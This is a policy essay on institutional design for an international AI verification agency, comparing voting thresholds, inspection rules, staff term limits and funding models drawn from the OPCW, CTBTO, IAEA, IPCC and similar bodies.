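Technical checks are probably the best way to ease American and Chinese fears of losing secrets. All the analysis could be done on site, and a smaller team could do it because fewer people would need to read code. Each government would still have to accept equipment that the other had helped to design. Governments may also praise a working method but never use it, as they did with the Trilateral Initiative.

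Singapore, a non-frontier state, has already tested an American company's model without revealing its test questions, but it has its own AI institute, which most countries lack. Laotian officials could use an ordinary laptop to check the digital signature on a result, which would confirm that a particular device had produced it and that nobody had altered it on the way. The signature would not show whether the device had been rigged to give false results. To judge that, they would need an engineer they trusted in the room when the United States and China took the ten boxes apart.

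## Whether supermajority and consensus rules protect sensitive findings

Even if a trustworthy device shows that an American company exceeded a training limit, governments may still vote on whether to accept the result. A sensitive finding, meaning a conclusion that a named state or company has broken a rule or built something dangerous, can lose such a vote however strong the evidence is. Founders usually respond by adjusting the voting threshold. They can require a simple majority, a supermajority such as two thirds or three quarters, or consensus, under which any one member can block the finding.

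Proposals often apply one threshold to three decisions that carry different risks:

- Opening an inspection. If a council wrongly agrees, the host loses some secrets and some time. If it wrongly refuses, nobody looks.
- Adopting a finding. A mistake either brands an innocent state or clears a guilty one.
- Acting on a finding, for example by suspending a member's rights or asking the UN Security Council for sanctions. A mistake here can do serious harm to a whole country.

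The MIRI draft, for instance, has its two-member council decide by consensus throughout.

### What happens by default

Suppose the United States asks an AI agency to inspect a data centre in China, and the agency's council has 41 members. Twenty governments favour the inspection, ten oppose it, and eleven abstain to avoid offending anyone. If the inspection needs the support of two thirds of all members, it fails because it has only 20 of the 28 votes required. If it goes ahead unless three quarters of all members vote to stop it, it happens because only ten of the 31 votes needed to block it have been cast. To change the outcome, the United States would have to win over eight of the abstaining governments under the first rule, while China would have to win over all eleven and ten of the inspection's supporters under the second.

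If a decision needs *q* votes on a council of *n* members, the blocking minority (the smallest number of members that can stop it) is *n* − *q* + 1. The main existing rules give the following blocking minorities.

| Decision | Rule | What a minority can do |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW council, most matters of substance | 28 of 41 must agree | 14 can block |
| OPCW challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 vote to stop it | 11 can keep it alive |
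| Test-ban inspection, opening | 30 of 51 must agree | 22 can prevent it |
| Test-ban inspection, continuing after the first report | Continues unless 26 of 51 vote to stop it | 26 are needed to keep it alive if all the others want to stop |
| IAEA board, finding against a state | More votes for than against | Abstainers have no effect |
| IMF, changes to its articles or to members' quotas | 85 per cent of weighted votes | Members with over 15 per cent of votes can block |

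The OPCW rules come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the University of Oslo publishes online. The council has only 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both have seats on the council, stopping the inspection still takes 31 votes, but only 39 members can cast them, so nine members can let the inspection go ahead by withholding their votes.

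This default favours the accuser about as much as any government would accept. Yet even the United States, which repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention in the treaty's early years, did not ask for an inspection. Such a rule achieves little if no government will risk making a request, so an AI agency might also let its own staff start an inspection.

The nuclear test ban makes an inspection harder to start but also hard to end. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the council must decide on a request within 96 hours, and 30 members must vote in favour. China had wanted a two-thirds rule, or 34 votes, but settled for 30 in talks with the United States. The inspectors report within 25 days, and their work then continues unless a majority of all members votes to stop it. Inspectors need 26 votes in favour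 to drill.

The two governments in the dispute may speak but not vote. If both have council seats, 49 voters remain, and 20 of them can prevent an inspection by abstaining. The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

For AI, the chemical weapons default seems the better model. Weeks after an underground explosion, inspectors can still look for traces of it, but a developer could delete the records of a training run before a council finished its first meeting. One safeguard in the test-ban treaty is still worth copying, because it deters false accusations without making true ones harder to investigate. According to the treaty text published by the CTBTO, if a state abuses its right to request inspections, the council can suspend that right or bar the state from serving on the council.

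### The vote to name perpetrators

In October 2017 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution to renew a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had been naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and the investigation ended. Until June 2018, OPCW staff could say whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who, according to UN News (2018).

Britain and 11 other countries then asked for a special session of all OPCW members, and more than 64 countries supported the request, as Sanders-Zakre reported in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (2018). Russia, whose veto had ended the earlier investigation, has no veto in such a session. Other states proposed five amendments, and none got more than 23 votes, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. On 27 June the members voted 82 to 24 to have the staff identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria.

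How the OPCW counts votes mattered as much as the threshold. A decision of the full membership needs two thirds of the members present and voting, so abstentions and absences don't count, as the disarmament blog The Trench explains. In this case 106 members voted for or against, so 71 votes were enough. If 18 of the other 87 members had voted no, the decision would have failed. If the convention had required two thirds of all 193 members, the 82 votes in favor would have fallen 47 short of the 129 needed.

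Russia complained, correctly, that 111 members had not supported the decision, but most of them had not opposed it either, and they knew that only members present would be counted. A better objection is that a small country with one diplomat covering several cities is more likely to miss a vote than Britain or Russia. An AI body with the same rule should therefore let members vote remotely.

The decision also faced a legal challenge. Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, argued that even a properly held vote cannot give an organisation a power its treaty does not contain. He saw checking a state's declared weapons and deciding who carried out an attack as different tasks. Russia said that only an amendment could add the new task, which would have given Russia a veto, because a single negative vote can defeat an amendment to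 the convention. Other lawyers may read the convention more broadly, but the founders of an AI agency could avoid this dispute by stating in the treaty that staff may name those responsible.

That November, Russia and its allies tried to limit the new power and lost by 82 votes to 30, according to Reuters in The Moscow Times (2018). They also challenged the budget, which members usually adopt by consensus. In 2023 the members voted Russia off the Executive Council for the first time and elected Ukraine to one of its region's three open seats, according to FDD (2024), an American think tank hostile to the Russian government. That precedent would probably lead American and Chinese officials to ask for guaranteed seats on an AI council.

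### Nineteen votes on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards agreement, its first such finding in 20 years. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). The resolution said Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" amounted to non-compliance, as quoted in the Kyabram Free Press' *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations*.

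The IAEA board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, so the finding passed comfortably, 19 to 3. Even if all 11 abstainers had voted no, it would have passed 19 to 14. Under the OPCW council's rule, which requires two thirds of all members, it would have needed 24 votes and failed. Under a consensus rule, any one of Russia, China or Burkina Faso could have blocked it.

The board has passed three more resolutions on Iran since then, and none would have met the OPCW council's standard. The first got 19 votes in November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and the second got 21 the following June, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). The third, which reported Iran to the Security Council, got 23 on 9 September 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear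 watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). That would have been one vote short of the OPCW standard. One member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, which would have had the same effect as a vote against under a rule that counts all members.

The low threshold let the board reach a finding but could not make Iran accept it. Iran announced a new enrichment site the same day, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel attacked the next day. Rumours of an attack were already circulating, so the vote may not have caused it. Iran's ambassador called the 2026 referral a "political tool". Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by then.

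The finding and the referral were separate decisions, made 15 months apart. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* notes that the referral needed its own resolution. Sanctions would need a third decision, by the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto them.

An AI treaty that relied on the Security Council to punish violations would have a serious flaw. The two frontier AI states are the most likely to be capable of a secret training run, and both could veto penalties against themselves. The treaty would need its own penalties, such as suspending a member's access to chips, markets or shared research, and the accused state should not be able to veto them.

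### Approval line by line

The UN climate panel, the IPCC, approves its summaries for policymakers by consensus. Government delegates go through the scientists' draft with the authors present, and any government can hold up a sentence until the others change or drop it. The scientists keep responsibility for the much longer underlying report, as Tony Oweke notes for the Council on Foreign Relations.

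Approval doesn't always weaken the text. *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (2016), by Katharine Mach and colleagues, found that the summaries of the panel's 2013–14 reports grew longer during approval. Delegates often want a clearer explanation or an extra example. But longer text isn't necessarily stronger, and a word count can't show whether the most sensitive statement was kept.

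Governments made one such deletion in Berlin in April 2014, while approving a summary on how to cut emissions. They removed figures that grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions were growing. The figures stayed in the full report, and several of its authors discussed the cuts in *Science* that year. This made the deletion visible and limited the damage, although far more officials read the summary than the report.

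Governments could not agree to print figures on emissions by income group, even though the figures did not accuse anyone of breaking a rule. They would hardly agree to print that OpenAI or DeepSeek had hidden a training run. Consensus can work for a general summary of AI research, provided the experts publish the full report unchanged. But when a finding accuses a company, consensus gives that company's home government an easy way to suppress it.

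Consensus can also stop rules from keeping up with technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses, updates its lists by consensus. Wasil and colleagues recount accusations that Russia has blocked those updates. An AI agency that needed consensus to lower a computing limit could still be enforcing the old one after developers had learned to build dangerous models with much less computation.

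### Requiring agreement from two groups

Under a double majority, a decision needs support within each of two groups of members, or by two different counts. The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, which pays developing countries to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has seven developing and seven developed countries on its executive committee. If consensus fails, a decision needs two thirds of those voting overall and a majority within each group. If all 14 members vote, any four countries from the same group can therefore block a decision. In practice the committee works by consensus, but each side negotiates knowing that the other can block.

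In the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, a decision put to a formal vote passes only if it has the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries and of countries that have given 60 per cent of the contributions. A few large donors can therefore block a decision, and so can a large enough number of small countries.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) lists other versions of these rules. It is an informal survey by a research group, and much of its information comes from conversations with language models. One example is the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. Its council has four blocs with different interests, and a majority in any of them can stop a decision that two thirds of the council supports. The United States never joined, and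 Forethought tentatively suggests that this was because the country did not get weighted votes.

A similar pairing for AI would require a majority of frontier states and a majority of non-frontier states. Since the United States and China are the only frontier states, both would have to agree, so each would have a veto, as in the MIRI draft. Unlike in that draft, the non-frontier states would also have a collective veto.

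Excluding the parties to a dispute makes this worse. If the United States accused China and neither could vote, nobody would be left in the frontier group. If only China were excluded, the United States could convict China with a single vote.

The founders could enlarge the group to six by adding the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. A majority would then be four. But those four countries are all American allies, so China could expect to lose most votes and would probably refuse to join. The founders would face a similar dispute over any other list of members.

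How abstentions are treated would matter here too. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists the 19 states that supported the June 2025 finding against Iran. Four of them, Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador and Morocco, belong to the main bloc of developing countries. Two developing countries voted against the finding, if China counts as one. The finding would therefore have passed by four votes to two under a rule requiring a majority of the developing countries that voted, but it would have failed under a rule requiring a majority of all developing countries on the board, because most of them abstained.

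A double majority is therefore a poor rule for approving findings but a reasonable one for setting standards. Governments can take months to agree on a computing limit, and both groups of countries have a fair claim to a say in it. Once they have agreed, whether a company exceeded the limit is a question of fact that does not depend on how Latin American or chip-making countries vote.

### Votes in proportion to money

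The IMF gives members votes largely in line with the size of their economies. Amending its articles or changing members' quotas takes 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has about 17 per cent, so it can veto these decisions. Forethought notes that no other country can do so alone. If the threshold were 80 per cent, the United States would lose its veto even with the same share of votes.

In a separate note, Forethought proposes weighted votes for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Governments would buy shares in the project and vote in proportion to them:

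- The United States would hold 52 per cent.
- Eight other founders would hold 15 per cent between them: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.
- All countries that agreed to stop training frontier models themselves would share 10 per cent, half of it equally and half by population.
- Other governments and private investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only governments could vote.

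Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights or setting its basic goals, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The second condition is the main constraint on the United States. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5 per cent, and could meet the first condition alone. It would still need five of the other eight founders to agree.

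Forethought defends the American majority as realistic because the United States would otherwise most likely build AGI without any partners. Its model is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that the United States could have replaced with its own system. Under Intelsat's interim rules, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which required some European support. After 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could meet without any European votes.

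Votes weighted by investment are defensible for a project that spends its members' money, but they would be a bad way to judge an accusation. If someone accused the United States of training a secret model outside the project, and the members decided the matter by simple majority, the United States could clear itself. Kenya would receive about 0.06 per cent of the shares for free, far below the 1 per cent of investment a country would need for a board seat.

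### False accusations and guilty states with friends

Governments that want a high voting threshold say it protects states from false accusations, and critics say it also protects guilty states. Both are right, and a simplified example shows how much the outcome depends on the accused state's allies.

Suppose 21 of a council's 41 members judge each case on the evidence, and each is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The other 20 vote by loyalty, so the accused state's friends always reject the accusation and its rivals always support it.

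| Accused state | Friends | Rivals | Chance of an adverse finding with 21 votes needed | Chance with 28 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 0 | 20 | 99% | 4% |
| Guilty | 10 | 10 | 99.9% | 37% |
| Guilty | 14 | 6 | 89% | 0% |

In the first case, a false finding by simple majority requires only one of the 21 fair-minded members to make a mistake, which is almost certain. Under a two-thirds rule, eight of them must be wrong at once, so an unpopular innocent state has real protection. In the last case, 14 loyal friends can block any finding, even if every other member sees the evidence and judges it correctly.

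The numbers are invented, and real governments rarely judge independently, since many follow their region's largest power. But the example shows that whether a vote meets a threshold depends on how many friends a state has, not on how good the evidence is. The United States and China can offer chips, loans and military protection, so they would usually resemble the guilty state with 14 friends. A smaller country with a large data centre and few allies, as Iran might one day be, would have more use for the threshold's protection.

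Better evidence can reduce both errors. If each fair-minded member were right 95 per cent of the time, the two-thirds rule's chance of catching the guilty state with ten friends and ten rivals would rise from 37 to about 98 per cent. Money spent on inspectors and equipment might therefore protect innocent states better than a long negotiation over the threshold, though it would not help against 14 friends who ignore the evidence.

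### Publishing findings without a vote

If governments vote out of loyalty, one answer is to let experts publish their findings and have governments vote only on the consequences. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does part of this. After a challenge inspection, the OPCW's director-general must send the inspectors' report to every member, along with the views of the accuser and the accused. The council then reviews the report, but no vote can keep it from the members. The test-ban treaty has a similar rule.

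In 2018, OPCW members voted to give the staff the power to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, before they knew whom the staff would name. A new team then published its findings without a vote on each, so Russia had no chance to vote them down when the team blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. Russia could vote against a penalty, but in April 2021 members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights in the organisation.

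The findings did not make Syria comply. Member states tried for about a decade to secure its compliance without success, and the situation changed only in 2025, after a new Syrian government had promised full cooperation, according to SIPRI. Separating findings from consequences allowed the names to be published when a vote might have prevented it, but it could not make member states willing to act on them.

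A supermajority rule also moves the pressure from governments to the staff. A state that can't outvote a finding has more reason to threaten the director, as the World Bank's rankings and Iran's attacks on Grossi suggest. The test-ban treaty leaves room for such pressure because it gives the inspected state 48 hours to propose changes to the draft report and requires the director-general to adopt them "wherever possible". An AI treaty should let the accused state correct plain errors but not require the director to rewrite the text.

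A published finding has consequences even if nobody votes to impose any. A company's share price could collapse, other governments could ban its model, and a rival could use the report to justify a missile strike. Experts therefore need a high standard of proof, and it helps if they keep to facts, such as how much computation a training run used. A council or court should judge whether that amount breaches the treaty, since the answer may depend on exemptions and intentions.

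A council that can order a second inspection might also keep the power to set a finding aside by a large majority. The Oxford plan for a scientific panel has a similar rule, which lets two thirds of a council change the experts' wording. The threshold should be even higher for a finding about a named state, and the original finding should stay public.

Before the World Trade Organization was founded in 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. Under the WTO's rules, a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. That made rulings harder to block, but appointing appeal judges still required consensus. The United States refused to agree to new ones, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. Similarly, an AI agency whose findings were all protected from a vote could still lose its ability to produce any if one government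 could block its budget or the appointment of its director.

### Which states each rule would suit

American and Chinese officials would both feel safest with a consensus rule, but it would also give the other side a veto. Without consensus, their interests differ. China has more support at the UN, so a rule that lets 14 of 41 members block a decision might protect it fairly reliably, while the United States could struggle to find 13 partners. American officials would therefore have more reason to ask for weighted votes or guaranteed seats. A rule that inspections go ahead unless a large majority objects should appeal to whichever government fears the other's cheating more than it fears being inspected.

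Simple majorities would give the non-frontier states the most power, at the risk that the frontier states would not join. A double majority would let the non-frontier states refuse a standard that suited only the frontier states, if they agreed among themselves. A public vote on findings would force many non-frontier states to support or offend a government they need. Laos, for example, may depend on Chinese loans, and Kenya on American chips. If the experts publish without a vote, officials in both countries can learn what the inspectors found without having to say whether they believe it.

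## Whether term limits, rotation and funding rules protect independence

Experts who can publish their findings without a vote still depend on others for their jobs and funding. If a committee of governments decides whether to renew the three-year contract of an AI agency's chief tester, she has a reason to avoid annoying those governments in the third year. She may also hope to work for a company she tests, or know that a donor will soon decide whether to keep funding her laboratory. All of this can influence her even if nobody threatens her, because she can work out what the governments, the company and the donor would like.

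Four common rules about jobs deal with different parts of this problem.

| Rule | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One long term that nobody can renew | The official has no reappointment to worry about | She will still want another job, and members are stuck with a bad choice |
| Short renewable terms | Members can drop a lazy or biased official without proving misconduct | They can drop an honest one just as easily |
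| Rotation of posts among regions | No country can treat a post as its own | The best candidate may come from the wrong region |
| Ban on later work for interested parties | A company can't reward leniency with a job straight away | Fewer people apply |

In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge on the WTO's appeal body, and cited rulings he had helped to write. The Council of Europe tried to prevent this kind of pressure on its human rights court by replacing judges' renewable six-year terms with a single nine-year term in 2010.

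A single term protects independence best when the person serving it is close to retirement. A judge who leaves at 68 may need no further favours, but an AI engineer who leaves an agency at 38 will need another job, and the best-paid jobs will be at the companies she has been testing.

### Seven years at the OPCW

The OPCW describes itself as a "non-career organisation". In July 1999, its members adopted a rule that normally limits staff to seven years' total service (OPCW, 2003). The limit applies to nearly all professional staff, but not to language or support staff. The CTBTO has the same maximum, and according to one of its job advertisements, it supports "staff rotation and knowledge transfer". Turnover gives more countries a chance at scarce posts and stops officials from spending decades with the same governments and companies. However, staff don't get one secure term, because the seven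 years usually consist of several shorter contracts.

OPCW members have made exceptions to the seven-year limit on staff tenure almost from the start. OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006) let the director-general keep some staff past the limit until April 2012, "as a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future". In 2011 members used the same words to extend the measure to April 2016 for verification and inspection work. The OPCW (2022) later stressed the need to maintain technical expertise in a decision on rehiring former inspectors.

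In November 2023 OPCW members accepted that the tenure policy might limit how well the secretariat could do its job. Their decision (OPCW, 2023) allowed one-year extensions, up to three per person, for no more than ten posts at a time. Most delegations had supported modest changes. But according to the *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), some opposed letting former staff return because this might further disadvantage regions that already had too few posts.

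In March 2025, the OPCW's Executive Council decided that up to 20 former staff at a time may return for a second seven years, normally after a break of at least three years (OPCW, 2025). The council will review this policy in 2027.

These decisions are good evidence that the limit made it harder for the OPCW to keep experienced people, since governments rarely reopen a staff rule four or five times without a reason. They don't show how much expertise it lost or whether any particular inspection suffered.

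The exceptions also weaken the protection of a fixed limit. An inspector in her seventh year can stay only if the director-general judges her work excellent, and she has to satisfy him again a year later, so she would be more likely to agree if he asked her to soften a report. A former inspector who hopes to return has to work elsewhere for three years first, perhaps at a chemical company. An AI agency that needed exceptions could instead offer a single three-year extension and have a panel of outside experts choose who gets it.

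Governments can also get around a limit on employees by lending staff. The CTBTO accepts junior officers and "cost-free experts" from governments. A similar arrangement damaged trust in the weapons inspectors in Iraq.

### What the limit would cost an AI agency

A tester hired in December 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3, would be reaching the seven-year limit now. Replacing her with someone who had trained a recent model might improve the agency's work, so in this respect a term limit does less harm in AI than in chemistry.

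If a term limit forced an official to leave, the agency would lose what she had learned about particular companies. She might remember that in 2023 a developer blamed a gap in its records on a power failure, then gave a different explanation in 2025. Her notes could preserve some of this knowledge, but confidentiality rules may restrict who can read them. A few months' overlap with her successor would preserve more.

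The larger cost comes from combining a term limit with a ban on working for AI companies afterwards. If the agency has 100 testers and each serves seven years, about 14 leave every year. If they are then barred from AI companies for two years, the agency will probably have to pay them for those years, or few good candidates will apply. It would be paying about 29 former testers at any time, which would add 29 per cent to its salary bill. A 14-year limit would halve the added cost.

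If the agency banned testers only from taking jobs at companies they had examined, experienced testers would soon be barred from most frontier companies, because there are only five to ten to test. Even under a complete ban, a company could still hire an official at five times her salary after two years. The agency should therefore also require staff to report job offers and to stop testing any company that has approached them.

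### Robert Watson's second term

Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist, had chaired the IPCC since 1997 and wanted a second term. In February 2001, soon after George W. Bush became president, an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Watson replaced. An American environmental group obtained the memo and published it in April 2002. The Bush administration backed Rajendra Pachauri of India instead, and on 19 April governments elected him by 76 votes to Watson's 49.

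The memo is clear evidence of what ExxonMobil wanted, but weaker evidence of why Watson lost. The IPCC had never had a chair from a developing country, which gave many governments a defensible reason to prefer Pachauri. Rotation among regions can therefore help a powerful state remove someone it dislikes, because it gives other governments a good reason to vote for the replacement. If ExxonMobil hoped for a milder panel, it did not get one, since the IPCC's 2007 report, produced under Pachauri, called the warming of the climate "unequivocal".

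In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC after critics found errors in its 2007 assessment report. The Council recommended that the chair serve for only one assessment, because it considered the existing maximum of two six-year terms too long in such a fast-moving and disputed field. Rajendra Pachauri, the chair at the time, stayed for another assessment, but each assessment since he left in 2015 has had a new chair.

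A one-assessment limit would also have ended Watson's time as chair in 2002, but he would have known throughout his term that no government could punish him by opposing his re-election. Six years may still be too long for someone leading an assessment of AI. Members of the UN's AI panel serve for three years, which keeps their knowledge fresher but makes reappointment a more pressing concern if they can serve again.

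### José Bustani's dismissal

Three days after Watson lost his election, OPCW members dismissed their director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. They had renewed his appointment by acclamation in 2000, a year before his first term ended, and his second term had three years left. A limit on his total service could not protect him from early dismissal.

The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* describes how Bustani was dismissed. In March 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation. The motion needed 28 votes and failed, with 17 in favour, 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of all members, where abstentions don't count, and they dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

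American officials accused Bustani of managing money poorly, being secretive and damaging staff morale. Bustani believed they wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq's membership would have allowed OPCW inspectors into the country while the United States was making its case for war. He also told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

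The tribunal, which hears employment cases from many international organisations, ruled for Bustani in July 2003. It found that members had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States, had given extremely vague reasons and had denied him a proper hearing. The OPCW had to pay him 50,000 euros in damages and his salary to the end of his term, with some deductions.

The tribunal accepted Bustani's claim that his dismissal was unlawful. It did not decide whether he had managed the OPCW badly or whether American pressure amounted to a misuse of authority. He had not asked for his job back, and by the time of the ruling his successor had been in office for about a year.

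Compensation also does little to deter a government from forcing a dismissal, because the organisation pays it. The United States contributed roughly a fifth of the OPCW's budget, so its share of the 50,000 euros would have been about 10,000. Rulings can take years. Kanth (2026) reported in *Trade* that the same tribunal had ordered the WTO to compensate two deputy directors-general whose contracts its new head had ended soon after she took office in March 2021.

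A fixed term protects a director only if the governments that appointed her can't end it at will. An AI treaty could apply the tribunal's reasoning by listing the kinds of serious misconduct that justify removal, having an independent panel hear the evidence, and keeping the director in office until the panel rules. The MIRI draft, by contrast, lets its American and Chinese council recall the director-general.

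Neither Watson nor Bustani seems to have given in to pressure. Their cases show that officials can lose their jobs for staying independent, but the cases where pressure worked may be those in which an official quietly gave way and kept the job.

### Which countries get the posts

In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted a general rule that nobody should succeed a compatriot in a senior UN post. But the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* found at least 30 senior posts that several nationals of the same country had held since 2007. Americans dominated 13 of them. Six French officials in succession had run UN peacekeeping since 1997, and six Americans had run the World Food Programme since 1992. An AI treaty would need to make such a rule binding, because a new director who wants a powerful government's support has a strong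 incentive to make an exception.

The UN's yearbooks list who held about 80 of the most senior posts in its Secretariat. Researchers traced these people's nationalities from 1947 to 2007 and compared each country's share of posts with its population, wealth and diplomacy. Sweden had about 0.1 per cent of the world's people but held 4.3 per cent of the posts on average, while China held about 1 per cent of them. In 2007 Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together had 12 per cent of the world's population and 47 per cent of the posts.

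When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts tended to rise by 0.6 to 0.7 points. This is a correlation, and the number of posts is only a rough measure of influence. Other governments may choose Swedes because they trust them to be fair, although measures of neutrality did not explain the pattern.

*Control, soft information, and the politics of international organizations staffing* (2017), by Michal Parízek, covers professional staff at 19 UN bodies, not just their top officials. The most powerful states had the most staff, but many bodies also employed relatively large numbers from very poor countries. Parízek argued that they did so because they need local knowledge of the places where they work. An AI agency would have less need for knowledge of poor countries, since it would mostly work in American and Chinese data centres.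 A country such as Laos might therefore get a smaller share of the jobs there than at a development agency.

In *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats* (2021), Parízek and Matthew Stephen found that staff across 35 UN bodies came to reflect the world's population more closely between 1997 and 2015. This happened mainly because powerful states lost some of their excess share of posts. The change was strongest in large, prominent organisations, which suggests that public criticism helps make staffing fairer.

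A country whose national holds a top job at a UN agency still seems to gain other jobs there. A comparison of 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022 found that a country's professional staff grew about 4 per cent a year faster while one of its nationals was head or deputy head. Support staff, whom agencies usually hire locally, showed no such effect. The same countries also gave the agencies more voluntary funding. Officials interviewed for *Behind closed doors* (2024) said that governments influence UN hiring through donations, personal networks and the grooming of candidates. A rotation rule for the director would do little to limit these forms of influence.

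### Dues, gifts and earmarks

Assessed contributions to an international organisation are compulsory dues, divided among its members by a formula. Voluntary contributions are gifts, and a donor that earmarks its gift decides what the organisation may spend it on.

When donors earmark their contributions, board members can have equal votes but little control over what the agency does. Suppose the board of an AI agency votes to test models in 50 African and Asian languages, but most of the agency's money comes from an American grant for testing cyberattacks. The agency will then mostly test cyberattacks. The Global Observatory's *The UN's Hidden Power Architecture* (2026) argues that several UN bodies already have this problem, including UNICEF and the World Food Programme. Their boards approve strategies but lack meaningful control over the funding.

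The World Health Organization (WHO) has been trying to reduce its dependence on donors. Compulsory dues covered only about 16 per cent of its 2020–21 budget, and most of the rest came with conditions. In 2022 its members agreed to raise dues in stages to half of the 2022–23 core budget by 2030–31. After two increases of 20 per cent and a large budget cut, dues should cover about a third of the core budget for 2026–27. That estimate is optimistic because the United States, which owed about a fifth of the dues, left WHO in January 2026.

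WHO's experience suggests that an AI agency should start with high dues, because raising them later can take a decade. It also shows that governments can avoid future dues by leaving.

### Who could pay for the computing?

An AI agency's computing costs may be manageable. If a frontier training run uses $1 billion of computing and inspectors repeat 60 of its 10,000 segments, the check would use about $6 million of computing. Checking ten such runs a year would cost about $60 million. Under the UN's current scale of assessments, the United States would pay about $13 million of that, China about $12 million, and a country on the minimum rate $600.

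The United States and China would then provide more than 40 per cent of the money. Either could threaten to stop paying, as Bustani said the United States had done at the OPCW. A reserve equal to one year's budget would weaken that threat. If the United States stopped paying its 22 per cent, the reserve could cover the shortfall for about four and a half years, longer than one presidential term.

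AI companies could also fund the body. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, gets about nine tenths of its income from fees. Charging AI companies would spare poorer governments the expense and make the businesses that create the risk pay for checking it. But an agency that earns a fee for each test loses income when it tells a company to stop releasing models. A yearly levy based on how much computing power each company owns would avoid this, since the company would pay the same whether its model passed or failed.

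The agency could collect the levy through governments. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states that possess chemical weapons pay for the inspections that verify the weapons' destruction. The OPCW, which carries out the inspections, ran short of cash in its early years partly because some of these states reimbursed it late, so an AI agency should ask for the money in advance.

Company gifts are riskier than dues or a levy. A company could donate time on its own chips, then withdraw it after a critical report. The company might also see what the agency was testing on those chips. Whether money is compulsory or voluntary matters more here than whether it comes from a company or a state. A German grant for one report, which Germany may not renew, can influence staff more than a compulsory levy on Google. An agency that accepts gifts should pool them, as Tucker and colleagues proposed for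 the UN's AI panel and its four donors.

### A director nobody can dismiss at will

American officials would gain something from a director with job security, because China could not threaten to remove her either. But they would lose a method of pressure that the United States has used successfully. A long term would also make the first appointment matter more. If neither the United States nor China could remove a director for eight years, each would want a veto over the appointment, and they might settle on someone too cautious to challenge either of them.

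Rotation and compulsory dues offer more to non-frontier states. A seven-year limit would open posts every year, so a Kenyan or Brazilian could apply without waiting for someone to retire. Secure funding would let the agency carry out work that no rich donor wanted.

A ban on later employment could be harder on those same recruits. An American tester barred from AI companies may find a well-paid post at a university, while a Kenyan who returns to Nairobi may find most of the jobs using her skills at companies the ban covers. Without generous pay during those two years, she might stay in New York or never apply.
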